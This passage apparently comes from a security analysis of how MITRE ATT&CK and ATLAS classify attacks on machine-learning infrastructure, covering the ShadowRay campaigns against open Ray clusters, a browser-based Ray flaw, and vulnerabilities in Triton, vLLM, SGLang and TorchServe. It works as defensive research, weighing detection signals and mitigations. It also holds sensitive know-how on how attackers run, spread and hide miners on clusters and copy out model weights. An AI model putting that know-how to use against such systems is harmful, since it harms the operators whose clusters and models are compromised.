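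ATLAS gives no observation for the remaining three steps, which are scanning for dashboards, using the Jobs API and replacing models. It should have given one for the Jobs API, because the job history showed attackers using it. It was right not to give one for replacing models, since Oligo Security found tokens that allowed someone to overwrite models but did not report that anyone had done so.

PromptRiskDB labels ShadowRay an incident, so a reader who counted the techniques in such cases would record it as a real example of a tampered model. For anyone arguing for new techniques, ShadowRay is good evidence that attackers submit jobs to Ray, but only weak evidence that they tamper with models or steal them.

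One of the ATT&CK entries, Unix Shell Configuration Modification, also looks like a mistake. It covers attackers who change a shell's start-up files so that their commands run whenever someone opens a shell. MITRE justifies the entry by saying that the attackers executed commands on interactive and reverse shells, which doesn't involve changing those files. ATT&CK's separate entry for running commands in a Unix shell would fit better. A defender who followed the current mapping would check the start-up files for changes that the researchers never reported in this campaign.

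Neither list has an entry for submitting a job. In the ATLAS case, MITRE does note under Exploit Public-Facing Application that anyone with network access could use the Jobs API to run code. None of the ATT&CK descriptions mentions the Jobs API, although a reader who looked up the CVE number would find it in the first sentence of that record. The Python entry comes closest to describing job submission, but MITRE uses it to describe how the attackers opened reverse shells. A defender who read only the ten technique names could not tell that Ray had accepted the attackers' code as ordinary work.

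### ShadowRay 2.0 and its mapping

In early November 2025, researchers at Oligo found another campaign that used the same entry point. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, attributed it to new attackers and thought it might have begun in September 2024. By November 2025, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. The researchers had confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers.

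The attackers kept their malware on GitLab until GitLab removed it on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub instead. GitHub took down their account on 17 November, and the attackers opened a new one within two hours.

The attackers spread this malware within a cluster by using Ray's own scheduler to find every working machine and start the malware on each. The compromised clusters then searched the internet for other open dashboards and sent them test jobs, and the attackers took over those that responded. One of the clusters they reached had more than a thousand machines.

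The attackers could also read Ray's error messages from failed jobs and correct their code. They used only about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors to avoid attention, and Ray's dashboard showed no use of graphics chips (GPUs) even while they were mining on them. Lumelsky and Elbaz also reported that the attackers stole database credentials and used clusters to flood other websites with traffic. Proprietary models were accessible on some machines, and one server had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. As in the first campaign, the researchers wrote that attackers could have stolen the models but did not report that they had.

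Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the attack as exploiting a flaw, but they also write that the attackers "didn't need to exploit a vulnerability" because they used Ray as designed. T1190 fits the first description much better than the second.

*ShadowRay Strikes Back*, by the security company Hive Pro, maps the second campaign to 23 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques under nine tactics. MITRE's record of the first campaign lists ten techniques. Hive Pro often lists both a technique and its sub-technique, such as Scheduled Task/Job and Cron, and without these duplicates its list has 17 entries. The attackers also did more in the second campaign, so the two lists would differ even if the same analyst had written both.

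Both lists include T1190, Python and Ingress Tool Transfer, and both cover hidden code and hijacked processors. Hive Pro adds entries for most of the new behaviour: Cron for the task that re-downloaded the malware every 15 minutes, Masquerading for miners disguised as system programs, and Network Denial of Service for the floods of traffic. ATT&CK's entries describe these behaviours well, and it would be hard to argue that any of them needs a machine-learning version.

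Hive Pro's mapping also lists nothing under Credential Access, although the attackers stole database credentials. It omits Unix Shell Configuration Modification too, even though Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that these attackers added commands to a shell's start-up file. That technique does appear in the mapping of the other campaign, where it doesn't seem to belong.

Hive Pro also lists nothing under Lateral Movement. This is defensible when a compromised cluster attacks another organisation's cluster, because the attacker is breaking into a new network, which T1190 covers. It is less clear for spread within a cluster. Ray makes many machines work together as one, so an analyst might reasonably treat the cluster as a single system that the attacker already controls, but the people cleaning up afterwards still need to know that the malware ran on every machine.

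ATT&CK may already have a suitable entry for this. Software Deployment Tools (T1072) covers attackers who use an organisation's central management software to run commands on many machines, and it is listed under both Execution and Lateral Movement. The attackers used Ray's scheduler in this way, although Ray is not a deployment tool in the usual sense. If T1072 applies, the omission is an error in the vendor's mapping rather than a gap in ATT&CK.

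Job submission is harder to match to an ATT&CK technique. Hive Pro gives sensible, Ray-specific advice to let only a small group of trusted users and service accounts submit jobs, but none of its 23 ATT&CK entries names the behaviour this is meant to prevent.

### An attack through a visitor's browser

Both ShadowRay campaigns depended on clusters that were open to the internet. CVE-2025-62593, a different vulnerability in Ray, could let attackers reach installations without direct internet exposure.

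OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces the Ray project's advisory. Ray checked the name a program sends with each request in order to block jobs from web browsers, but Firefox and Safari let a web page change that name. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a private address as part of the attacker's website, to make a visitor's browser submit a job to Ray. The visitor only had to open a malicious page or see a malicious advertisement.

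The main targets were developers running Ray on their own computers. According to the advisory, an attacker could also use the browser to reach Ray on other machines inside a private company network.

This time, Ray's developers accepted that they had a vulnerability. MITRE's CVE record, *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), published on 26 November 2025, gives a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, has no "disputed" tag, and lists every version before 2.52.0 as affected. The outcome is still much the same as in CVE-2023-48022, because a stranger's job runs without anyone having logged in. The advisory attributes the vulnerability partly to the long-standing decision not to require authentication for the Jobs API.

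The vulnerability also weakens Anyscale's argument about controlled networks. Even if a company kept its cluster off the internet, the cluster could run an attacker's job if an employee opened a malicious web page. Anyscale could reply that a network isn't strictly controlled if people browse the web from it, but that standard would exclude many ordinary office networks.

When CISA assessed the vulnerability in November 2025, it recorded only a proof of concept, meaning code that shows an attack is possible. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA listed the vulnerability as exploited on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) also reports the three-day limit.

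Cyber Trackr's *Ray-Project Ray Code Injection Vulnerability* reproduces CISA's description, which mentions developers and the two browsers but no attackers or victims. The listing is strong evidence that someone used the vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether they reached only developers' own computers or also clusters on private networks.

T1190 is a poor fit for either target, because a developer's laptop or a private cluster is not normally internet-facing. Calling Ray public-facing because any website could reach it through a browser would mean calling almost any program on an office computer public-facing too. Much of the advice under T1190 would also be useless, although patching would still work. Taking Ray off the public internet doesn't help if it was never on it, and the job arrives from the user's own browser, not at a public address where a defender might be watching.

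Drive-by Compromise (T1189) better describes how the attacker gets in. It covers attackers who gain access when someone visits a website, including through malicious advertisements. But such attacks usually exploit a flaw in the browser, so a defender would think of updating the browser and watching for programs that it starts. Here the flaw was in Ray, which also started the attacker's program.

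If the job goes to a cluster elsewhere on the network, an analyst might add Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), which covers using a flaw in an internal service to move to another machine. This would point the defender towards the cluster. However, T1210 is a Lateral Movement technique, and it is debatable whether an attacker who only has a page open in somebody's browser has a foothold to move from. Exploitation for Client Execution (T1203), which MITRE mentions as a possible companion to T1190, covers flaws in programs such as browsers and document readers. It could loosely describe an attack on Ray running on a laptop, but not on a shared cluster.

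The most defensible mapping is therefore Drive-by Compromise for a developer's computer, with Exploitation of Remote Services added for a private cluster. This mapping shares no Initial Access technique with ShadowRay's, even though in both cases the attacker's code ran for the same reason and Ray's job history would be one of the first places to look for it.

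## Is submitting a malicious job the same technique as exploiting a public application?

An outsider who sends a job to an open Ray cluster gets into the network and runs code there with a single request. MITRE records that request as Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), a technique for getting in. But an attacker can also submit a job from inside the network or with a stolen login. MITRE's six factors for comparing behaviours help show whether T1190 can cover all three cases.

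### Objective and actions

The objective of ShadowRay's attackers arguably fits T1190, because they needed no separate step to run their code, and the same is true of many T1190 procedures. For example, MITRE writes that the group APT28 used public exploits "to gain execution" on Exchange mail servers.

However, T1190 belongs only to the Initial Access tactic, and an attacker who is already inside the network submits a job to run code, which is Execution. Strom and colleagues allow one action to match several ATT&CK entries. In their example, an attacker who sends commands to malware over ordinary web traffic on port 8088 uses both a web protocol and a non-standard port, which have separate entries. The record of ShadowRay could therefore include an entry for job submission alongside T1190.

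When comparing the actions involved in two techniques, Strom and colleagues ask whether the "trigger" differs even if the result is the same. In a typical T1190 attack, the attacker sends input that makes a program do something its designers never intended. A malicious job is an ordinary request that Ray handles as designed. According to Ray's *Security*, Ray does not distinguish between tuning a model and installing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence.

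An open cluster can still count as a misconfiguration under T1190. A vulnerability record, reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351*, describes Ray 2.52.0 as having an insecure default because its login check is off unless the operator turns it on.

This supports using T1190 for open clusters, but the attacker's action doesn't depend on the misconfiguration. If the bank turned on the login check and somebody stole the token, the thief would send the same kind of request, Ray would run it the same way, and the same kind of record would appear in the job history. Yet T1190 would cover the attack only before the bank turned on the check.

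### Use and requirements

The case for a separate job-submission entry is weakest on real-world use. Both ShadowRay campaigns started on clusters open to the internet, so T1190 can describe how those attackers got in. The attackers also worked in similar ways, which is a reason not to divide job submission any further. The evidence for other routes is thinner and rests mainly on CISA's listing of the browser attack.

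T1190 requires an internet-facing system with a weakness in it. An attacker who submits a job needs a network route to the cluster and, if the operator has turned on authentication, a token. These requirements coincide on an open cluster but have little in common on a private one.

Ray's Jobs API, its dashboard interface and Ray Client, which lets a developer work with a remote cluster interactively, all give complete access to the cluster. Ray also passes Python objects between machines in a format that can run code when a program loads it. A technique entry limited to the Jobs API would therefore be too narrow, and a defender who watched only that API could miss code sent through Ray Client.

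### T1190's analytics on a Ray cluster

The analytics for ordinary servers in MITRE's detection strategy for T1190 check for much the same sequence: a strange request, errors or a crash, a server process that starts a shell, and outbound traffic. Ray clusters usually run on Linux, often in containers or on rented cloud machines, so three of the seven analytics matter most.

The Linux analytic starts with suspicious entries in the web server's log and a burst of errors. The defender then looks for a web server or interpreter that starts a shell or a download tool, or writes a web shell. The container analytic starts with logs from the component that lets outside traffic into a Kubernetes cluster, and the cloud analytic uses logs from the provider's load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among machines. For these two analytics, the defender also looks for requests to the cloud's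 metadata service, where a machine can obtain its own credentials.

On Ray, the request is a poor sign of an attack. MITRE's examples of suspicious input include SQL injection and attempts to reach files outside the web directory, and a malicious job submission needs neither. It does contain a command, but so does every legitimate submission.

Errors don't do much to reveal an attack either, because an open cluster accepts a stranger's job without returning one. Some of the second ShadowRay group's jobs did fail, but only after Ray had accepted them, and data scientists' jobs often fail too.

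The third event would cause false alarms, because MITRE includes Python in the list of interpreters to watch and a Ray cluster runs Python programs all day. Many of these programs start a shell or a download tool to fetch data and software. The strategy lets defenders exempt programs that a server normally starts, but the bank would have to exempt Python and the shell, which ShadowRay's attackers used.

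Outbound traffic is the most useful of the four. A miner usually has to contact its pool, and a reverse shell has to connect to the attacker. A connection from the cluster to an unfamiliar address is suspicious if the bank keeps approved packages and data on its own network, but routine if jobs can download anything from the internet. Requests to the metadata service for credentials may also be legitimate, since jobs need credentials to reach cloud storage.

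MITRE takes a better approach in the two analytics least relevant to Ray, which cover ESXi and network devices such as routers. There it tells defenders to list the addresses from which administrators normally connect. A similar list for Ray would catch a stranger's job even if the job looked ordinary. The rules don't prevent MITRE from adding this to the Linux and container analytics, so this part of the problem doesn't by itself require a new technique.

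### Signals that distinguish malicious jobs

A defender can learn more from how a job differs from the cluster's usual work than from signs of exploitation. The submitter's identity is probably the best signal, if the cluster records it. A job from an account that has never used the cluster is worth investigating, and so is an unusual job from a service account that normally runs a single nightly pipeline.

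Even without a login, the source network can help identify a malicious job, because most jobs on the bank's cluster should come from a few development machines and pipeline servers. It doesn't help if the attacker controls one of those machines, or if a malicious web page makes a developer's browser submit the job.

The entry command, which starts the job, can also help reveal a malicious job. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious container orchestration job* describes a commercial alert for jobs with a command line that is rare compared with the past 30 days of activity. The vendor rates the alert as low severity, which seems right because new but harmless experiments could trigger it. An attacker can also make the command look ordinary by giving a script a common name such as train.py.

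Requested packages are the software a job asks Ray to install. A mining program or network-scanning tool would stand out on a cluster that normally installs machine-learning libraries. But researchers often try new packages, and attackers can download tools after the job has started.

The last signal is the job's pattern of resource use. An alarm for machines at full load could have missed the second ShadowRay group, which kept its miners below that level, and Ray's dashboard didn't show the group's GPU use. A defender would do better to compare the resources a job requested with the use that the operating system or cloud provider measured.

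These signals are much less useful if they also appear often in normal work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's cluster runs 2,000 legitimate jobs a day (60,000 in a 30-day month) and one malicious job a month. If a rule based on shells and outbound connections fired on 5 per cent of the legitimate jobs, it would produce 3,000 false alerts a month. Even if the rule also caught the malicious job, only one alert in 3,001 would be real, a precision of about 0.03 per cent.

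A narrower rule might require both an unfamiliar command and an unfamiliar submitter or network. If it fired on 0.1 per cent of legitimate jobs, the bank would get 60 false alerts a month, and precision would rise to about 1.6 per cent. At ten minutes an alert, the first rule would take an analyst 500 hours a month and the second would take ten. Half of the alerts would be real only if the rule fired on no more than one legitimate job in 60,000.

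The example doesn't show that a real rule would reach 0.1 per cent, or that it would catch the attack. A thief who used a colleague's token and a script called train.py might not trigger it. The calculation also counts every alert as separate work, although one faulty pipeline might cause most of them and an analyst could exempt it quickly. The improvement doesn't depend on ATT&CK either, because the bank could write the narrower rule today.

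As with the ipconfig command, a defender may prefer to log most of these signals without raising an alert each time. A searchable record of who submitted what, and from where, would help in a later investigation even if nobody reviewed it at the time.

On the detection factor, then, T1190 deserves credit for outbound traffic but leads the defender away from the job records that matter most.

### Which controls work against a malicious job?

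T1190's eight mitigations are more useful here than its analytics. The table compares their likely effects on an open cluster and on a private cluster where the attacker has a stolen token.

| T1190 mitigation | Stranger submits a job to an open cluster | Attacker uses a stolen token on a private cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Update software | Fixes bugs, but may leave authentication off | Little effect |
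| Scan for vulnerabilities | Can find the open interface | Little effect |
| Web application firewall | Little effect on a well-formed request | Little effect |
| Limit access over the network | Stops the job from arriving | Works if the attacker's machine is outside the permitted range |
| Segment the network | Limits spread beyond the cluster | Limits spread beyond the cluster |
| Filter outbound traffic | Obstructs miners and reverse shells | Obstructs miners and reverse shells |
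| Isolate the application | Limits what the job can reach | Limits what the job can reach |
| Reduce service accounts' rights | Limits what the job can do | Limits what the job can do |

T1190 gives a Ray operator reasonable controls. MITRE recommends limiting network access, which would have stopped the attackers from reaching the ShadowRay clusters. Several of the other mitigations limit the damage even if the token is stolen.

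A team may start with patching, which works for some Ray attacks but not others. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), a post for Anyscale, describes upgrading as the whole remedy for the browser attack. Ray 2.52.0 replaced the faulty check on browser requests. It also introduced token authentication but left it off by default. A team could therefore install 2.52.0, correctly record the browser flaw as fixed, and still have a cluster that runs jobs for anyone who can connect to it.

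MITRE lists no authentication mitigation under T1190. A login check on the Jobs API would stop a stranger who could reach the cluster, even if network restrictions had failed. Ray's developers recommend putting network restrictions or an authentication service in front of the dashboard and similar interfaces.

Saglam explains that when network isolation is the only protection, every machine and service inside the permitted network can in effect submit work to the cluster. If the bank treats its whole office network as trusted, a compromised printer has the same access to the cluster as the data scientist.

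Admission rules could narrow this further by having a gateway or the Kubernetes cluster check each job's submitter, container image, packages and requested resources against a policy before the job starts. T1190's mitigations do not include this control. It works well for routine pipelines, which run the same code every night, but is less suitable for research, because an approved image can still run malicious Python and data scientists would resent waiting for approval of every experiment.

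The operator can also limit the credentials available to each job. A fraud-detection job needs the payment data and somewhere to save its model, but not access to every storage location the bank owns. T1190's advice on service accounts already covers this principle. However, the operator can't rely on Ray to isolate jobs on the same cluster or keep their credentials separate. Ray's developers say that workloads needing separation should run on separate clusters.

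Ray is also developing sandboxes, which run untrusted code in a restricted environment on the cluster's machines. Ray's guide labels the feature alpha and describes it mainly as a way to run code written by language models. A developer's program creates the sandbox, so a malicious job that doesn't use one wouldn't necessarily be contained.

Platform providers can make some of these choices for their customers. For example, Red Hat's platform for running AI systems, OpenShift AI 3.0, includes network isolation, authentication and access control for Ray clusters. This may help a small team more than any catalogue entry, since the team doesn't have to know about the problem first.

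### Ray's token authentication

For token authentication, the operator generates a secret string, called a token, and copies it to every machine in the cluster and every computer that needs to connect. Each request has to include the token. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, the server compares it with the token the server started with, and returns error 401 if the token is missing or 403 if it is wrong.

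These errors make T1190's cloud analytic more useful because the defender can count refused requests, and a burst of them could mean that someone is trying to get in. But only failed attempts produce these errors, so counting them won't reveal an attacker who has stolen the right token.

Ray's developers are introducing the check in stages. According to Ray's guide for the current release, authentication is on by default for new clusters that a Python script starts on a developer's own computer. An operator who starts a cluster from the command line without a token gets a warning, but the cluster still runs without authentication. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster. According to Ray's newer guide, the command will then no longer start a cluster without a token unless the operator disables authentication.

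This should greatly reduce the number of clusters left open by accident, which is the part of the problem that T1190 describes best. It won't help operators who stay on old versions or turn the check off. It will also make stolen tokens more useful to attackers, because many clusters currently don't require one.

Everyone shares the same token, so it shows that the submitter had permission but not who they were. It never expires, and Ray stores it as plain text. Ray also sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so someone who can read the network traffic can copy it.

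KubeRay, the software that usually manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes, puts the token in an environment variable in every Ray container, according to Ray's guide. Programs can normally read the environment variables of the container they run in, so one malicious job could probably collect the token and send it to the attacker for later use.

Since version 2.55.0, operators have had a better option, described in Ray's guide to Kubernetes permissions. Ray can use Kubernetes to check each user's own credentials, so the operator can grant a user access to a particular cluster and withdraw it without affecting anyone else. Because Ray caches recent checks, it may keep accepting the user's credentials for up to five minutes after access is withdrawn.

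To remove one person who has the shared token, the operator must restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everybody else, whereas with Kubernetes credentials the operator only has to delete one permission. Kubernetes credentials also give the defender an identity to monitor, although someone still has to match the login to the job in the logs. The permission covers the whole cluster, so a user who can submit one job can submit any job.

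### Other entries that could cover job submission

ATT&CK's T1133 may describe getting into an open cluster better than T1190 does. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1133 External Remote Services* reproduces a description of the technique that includes access through "an exposed service that doesn’t require authentication". The examples are the Docker and Kubernetes management interfaces and the Kubernetes dashboard. The Center also lists strong authentication as a control for the technique.

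Microsoft's *Exposed sensitive interfaces*, which maps to the same ATT&CK technique, matches Ray even more closely. It covers cluster services that require no login by default because their makers never meant them to be exposed to the internet. Its examples include Kubeflow and Argo Workflows, and its controls are network limits, strong authentication and segmentation.

An analyst could reasonably record ShadowRay under External Remote Services, alone or alongside T1190, which would supply the missing advice on authentication. ATT&CK also has an analytic for exposed container services, reproduced in Glexia's *Analytic 1007*, that begins with a connection from an unauthorised outside address instead of a malformed request. But External Remote Services describes how the attacker gets in or keeps access, not how they get the cluster to run code.

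Ray has a scheduler and runs jobs, but these words mean something different in ATT&CK's Scheduled Task/Job technique. The technique is about running programs at a set time, as Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1053 Scheduled Task/Job Mappings* shows. Ray's scheduler mainly decides which machine will run the work, and an attacker who submits a malicious job normally wants it to run immediately.

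The sub-technique for Kubernetes is a little closer to describing the submission of a malicious job. MITRE's older detection advice was to look for new one-off jobs as well as recurring ones. The log filter in the current strategy, reproduced in Y-Security's *DET0206 Detection of Malicious Kubernetes CronJob Scheduling* (2025), selects only recurring jobs, so a defender who copied it would miss a malicious job that ran once.

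Detection guidance for the broader technique is still useful. For Windows, MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) lists unexpected task authors as a setting that defenders can adjust. Splunk's *Detection*, a rule for new recurring jobs in Kubernetes, collects the user, source address and container image. The bank could use the same fields for jobs submitted through Kubernetes, but it would need another data source for jobs sent directly to Ray.

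The Software Deployment Tools technique better matches what the scheduler does. The examples in MITRE's *Software Deployment Tools* (2017) include Microsoft Intune and AWS Systems Manager, which administrators use to run commands on many machines. MITRE recommends multi-factor authentication and limiting access to a few administrators. Some tools can be set to deploy only signed programs, which resembles an admission rule for jobs, and MITRE advises keeping the signing certificates for these tools on a separate system.

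MITRE's *Detection of Adversary Abuse of Software Deployment Tools* includes lists of approved deployers and expected target machines, as well as a check for deployments outside maintenance windows. A list of approved submitters would work on Ray, but the maintenance-window check would not, because data scientists run experiments at all hours. It is normal for a training job to occupy every machine in a cluster overnight, whereas an administrator would rarely install software on every laptop at 3 a.m.

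Container Administration Command is the closest match on both detection and controls. MITRE's advice there to watch for unusual accounts and addresses, require logins and limit roles would suit Ray with small changes.

The entry's definition covers commands sent to a container through a service that manages containers, and its only platform is Containers. Ray can run directly on virtual machines, without containers. Even when Ray runs in containers, the attacker submits a program for it to run, which doesn't require Ray to issue a container command. MITRE could widen the definition, but an analyst would need some effort to apply the present wording.

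### When nothing is exploited

Suppose a contractor leaves the bank and keeps a copy of the Ray token. An attacker steals the token from the contractor's laptop, gets into the bank's network and submits a mining job. T1190 doesn't cover the job, because the cluster isn't on the public internet, its software is up to date, and authentication is working.

MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) covers part of the attack, because the token is a stolen credential. Its mitigations include multi-factor authentication, blocking logins from outside permitted address ranges, and not storing credentials in plain text. Blocking logins by address would help the bank. Multi-factor authentication wouldn't work with Ray's shared token alone, but the bank could require it at a gateway in front of the cluster.

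The analytics depend even more on how the bank has set up authentication. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) includes one for Kubernetes credentials used from unexpected machines or addresses, which could work if Ray checks users through Kubernetes. If users share a token, the defender can't look for odd behaviour by individual accounts and can examine only the source address and the job itself.

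Valid Accounts also covers only the use of the stolen credential, so an analyst would probably add ATT&CK's entry for Python to record the code that ran. That would be accurate, but a defender who followed it would look for malicious Python on a machine where almost everything is Python. Neither entry directs the defender to Ray's records of who submitted the job, with what command and which packages.

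An employee who submits a mining job with their own permission is harder to fit into ATT&CK. Valid Accounts covers attackers who obtain somebody else's credentials, and Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK focuses on external attackers. Insider misuse is therefore weak support for a new entry, even though the signals and controls would be much the same. The stolen token is much better support because it is an ordinary external attack that T1190 does not describe.

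### Which outcome do the factors favour?

A sub-technique of T1190 is the worst of MITRE's three options, because a sub-technique has to be a form of its parent, and an attacker can submit a malicious job without exploiting anything or accessing a public-facing system. Adding a sentence about Ray to T1190 would be harmless and might help operators of open clusters, but it wouldn't help with private ones.

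The choice is between broadening an existing Execution technique and creating a new one. Container Administration Command is the best candidate to broaden because its controls already fit and MITRE could add an analytic for cluster schedulers to its detection strategy. Strom and colleagues prefer broadening a technique when defenders would counter both behaviours in the same way.

The factors narrowly favour a new technique under Execution. Submitting a job differs from T1190 in its objective, its trigger and the records a defender needs. It differs less from Container Administration Command, but that entry would have to be broadened to cover systems without containers and workloads that routinely run new programs. MITRE faced a similar choice with VMware's ESXi and gave it a separate entry, even though many of its signs and controls resemble those for containers.

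The new technique should cover submitting work to any compute cluster, with Ray as one example. This would avoid a separate entry for each product and would fit open clusters, browser attacks and stolen tokens equally well. When the cluster was open to the internet, analysts could still use T1190 or External Remote Services to record how the attacker got in. If MITRE expanded Container Administration Command instead, defenders would get most of the same benefit, as long as the new analytic used the scheduler's job records.

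## When do attacks on model-serving APIs fit the generic technique?

Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) should fit a serving API better than it fits a Ray cluster, because companies often put serving APIs on the internet on purpose and the program behind one is much like any other web server. If an attacker uses a bug to take over that program, T1190 should describe the attack about as well as it describes the SharePoint break-ins.

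An attacker can also use the server's management functions, such as loading a new model, or send only the kind of requests a paying customer would. Defenders need different records and controls for each of these attacks.

| Attack | Where a defender would see it | Main controls | Entries that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bug in the server | Errors, crashes, programs that the server starts | Patches, network limits | T1190 |
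| Using a management function to load a model or copy one out | Management log: which model, from or to where, at whose request | Local-only interface, login, list of approved model sources | T1190 if the interface is open to the internet; Valid Accounts if the attacker has a stolen token |
| Copying a model's behaviour through ordinary requests | Patterns across accounts in the usage records | Account checks, usage limits, less detailed answers | ATLAS's Extract AI Model |

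### Bugs in the server

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is an open-source program that can serve models from all the main AI frameworks. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an August 2025 advisory from the security company Wiz, describes three vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine to take over a server without logging in. The attack starts with a request that makes Triton reveal internal information in an error message and ends with the attacker's code running on the server. Wiz warned that the attacker could then steal models, read customers' data, change the model's answers or move on to other machines.

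Most of this matches T1190's detection strategy. The first request produces an error. If the attacker's code then starts a shell, the shell stands out much more than it would on the bank's Ray cluster, because a serving process normally does little except load models and answer requests. The match is imperfect because the middle of the attack consists of valid API calls, and an attacker who controls the server's memory might copy a model or alter its answers without starting a new program. But intruders on mail servers and databases can also avoid starting new programs, so this is hardly a reason for a machine-learning entry.

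T1190's advice on patching also applies here. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, less than three months after Wiz reported them. Operators have to update both the server and its Python backend, the component that runs models written in Python. Triton sometimes uses this component for other models too, so a server with no Python models may still be vulnerable. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a separate memory flaw found by contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own. Attackers could also exploit this flaw without logging in, and NVIDIA issued an update for it.

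A similar flaw affected vLLM, a widely used program for serving large language models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an attacker could exploit a bug in the video decoder to run commands on a server running a video model by sending it a link to a malicious video. The default installation has no login, and turning on vLLM's API key did not prevent the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical because the attack requires no login or user action. Orca Security advised operators to update to version 0.14.1 and knew of no publicly confirmed attacks at the time.

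Restricting a server's outbound traffic, one of T1190's mitigations, is more useful against this flaw than MITRE's wording suggests. MITRE recommends it mainly to limit what an attacker can do after getting in, and warns that it may not prevent exploitation. But a vLLM server has to download the malicious video before the bug can do any harm. vLLM's *Security*, the developers' guide, recommends listing the domains from which the server may fetch media, which would stop an attack that relied on a link to any other domain.

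Patching is less reliable than these two cases suggest. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) records another vLLM memory flaw, which attackers could reach by sending prompts as embeddings, the numerical form in which a model processes text. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains that the first fix only turned this feature off by default, so attackers could still crash a server whose operator had turned it on. The vulnerability tracker for the Linux distribution NixOS lists a later gap in the same protection, which vLLM's developers closed in version 0.26.0, so operators who needed the feature had to update at least three times.

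Sometimes no patch was available for SGLang, another program for serving language models. *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) is a note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. It describes an optional backup feature that opens a network port with no login and loads whatever arrives there as pickle, a Python file format that can contain code. SGLang's maintainers had not replied to CERT/CC when it published the note in July 2026. CERT/CC recommended restricting access, segmenting the network and changing one setting. T1190 already includes the first two measures.

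T1190's detection advice needs small additions for this flaw. MITRE's examples of suspicious input include a marker for Java objects that can carry an attack, but none for pickle. The attack may not appear in the web server's log because the port is separate from SGLang's web API, so a defender would need records of network connections. MITRE could add both points to the Linux analytic in a sentence or two.

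The number of such flaws supports a general entry. Orca Security reported three in SGLang in March 2026, researchers disclosed another in April, and CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported three more in May. July's disclosures brought the total for this one product to at least 14 in five months. Most defenders would respond to all of them in the same few ways, so separate techniques would add little.

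### Using the server's management functions

TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models, has a management API that lets administrators add and remove models while it runs. In 2023, Oligo Security found that this API accepted connections from any address by default, although TorchServe's documentation said that only programs on the same machine could reach it. The API required no login and would fetch a model from anywhere on the internet.

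A TorchServe model can include Python code, which the server runs. Anyone who could ask the server to load a model could therefore run code on it, much as anyone who could submit a job to an open Ray cluster could run code there. Oligo Security's scans found tens of thousands of exposed addresses, some belonging to Fortune 500 companies, and its own tests showed that the method works. This evidence doesn't show that criminals have used the method.

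As with Ray, installing the update was not enough, because version 0.8.2 only added a warning about fetching models from any address. CSA Singapore's government alert *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* states that the update did not resolve this problem and advises administrators to configure the management interface correctly and accept models only from trusted domains. Oligo's researchers also found a conventional bug, covered by T1190, in how TorchServe read configuration files inside models.

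A request to load a malicious model, like a malicious Ray job, can be valid and cause no error. T1190's detection strategy therefore gives a defender little evidence of an attack until the model's code opens an outbound connection or starts a shell.

The management log is much more useful. In an example from PyTorch's *Model API Control*, TorchServe's access log records the time of a request to load a model, the address it came from and the web address of the model. The bank could compare these details with its deployment records. Its models should come from MLflow's storage, at the request of the deployment pipeline, after passing the approval gate. Loading a model from an unfamiliar website would be suspicious even if the request came from the right machine.

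This is also easier to detect than a malicious Ray job. Suppose the bank runs 60,000 Ray jobs a month but loads only 20 models into its serving systems. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each model could check all 20 in under three and a half hours, without any rule to pick out the unusual ones. A company that loads thousands of models a day would need automation, but it could still check each model against a list of approved sources.

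An attacker can sometimes steal a model through a management function without running any code. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC disclosed six more vulnerabilities in SGLang, with no patches available. If the operator had set no API key, a stranger could copy the entire model using two functions for sending weights between machines. Another flaw could cause the function that updates the model's weights to run code hidden in a file from Hugging Face.

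Only the last event in T1190's detection strategy, an outbound connection, would help a defender detect the theft of weights. The size of the transfer would be a much better clue. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is as much data as 70 million typical answers if each is two kilobytes long. Some training systems regularly send new weights to serving machines, so a defender would need to check the destination as well as the volume.

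CERT/CC also recommends that operators disable any endpoints they don't use (endpoints are the addresses at which an API offers its functions). T1190's mitigations don't include this, although MITRE gives similar advice for defending against web shells.

The harmful part of an attack can also be in the model rather than in any request. The Hacker News (2026) reported an SGLang flaw in April that let an attacker run commands through a crafted model file. T1190 may fit because the server has a bug, but a defender who examined only the requests could miss the cause. MITRE ATLAS has an entry for malicious code inside model files, Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002).

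T1190 is a reasonable label when the management interface is open to the internet. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS catalogue, MITRE applies ATLAS's version of T1190 to a similar case, a researcher's discovery in January 2026 of hundreds of exposed control interfaces for the AI assistant ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw. The ATLAS wording fits TorchServe awkwardly, however. It includes "a design vulnerability", which suits an interface with no login, but it also requires the attacker to cause unintended behaviour, and the interface is intended for loading models.

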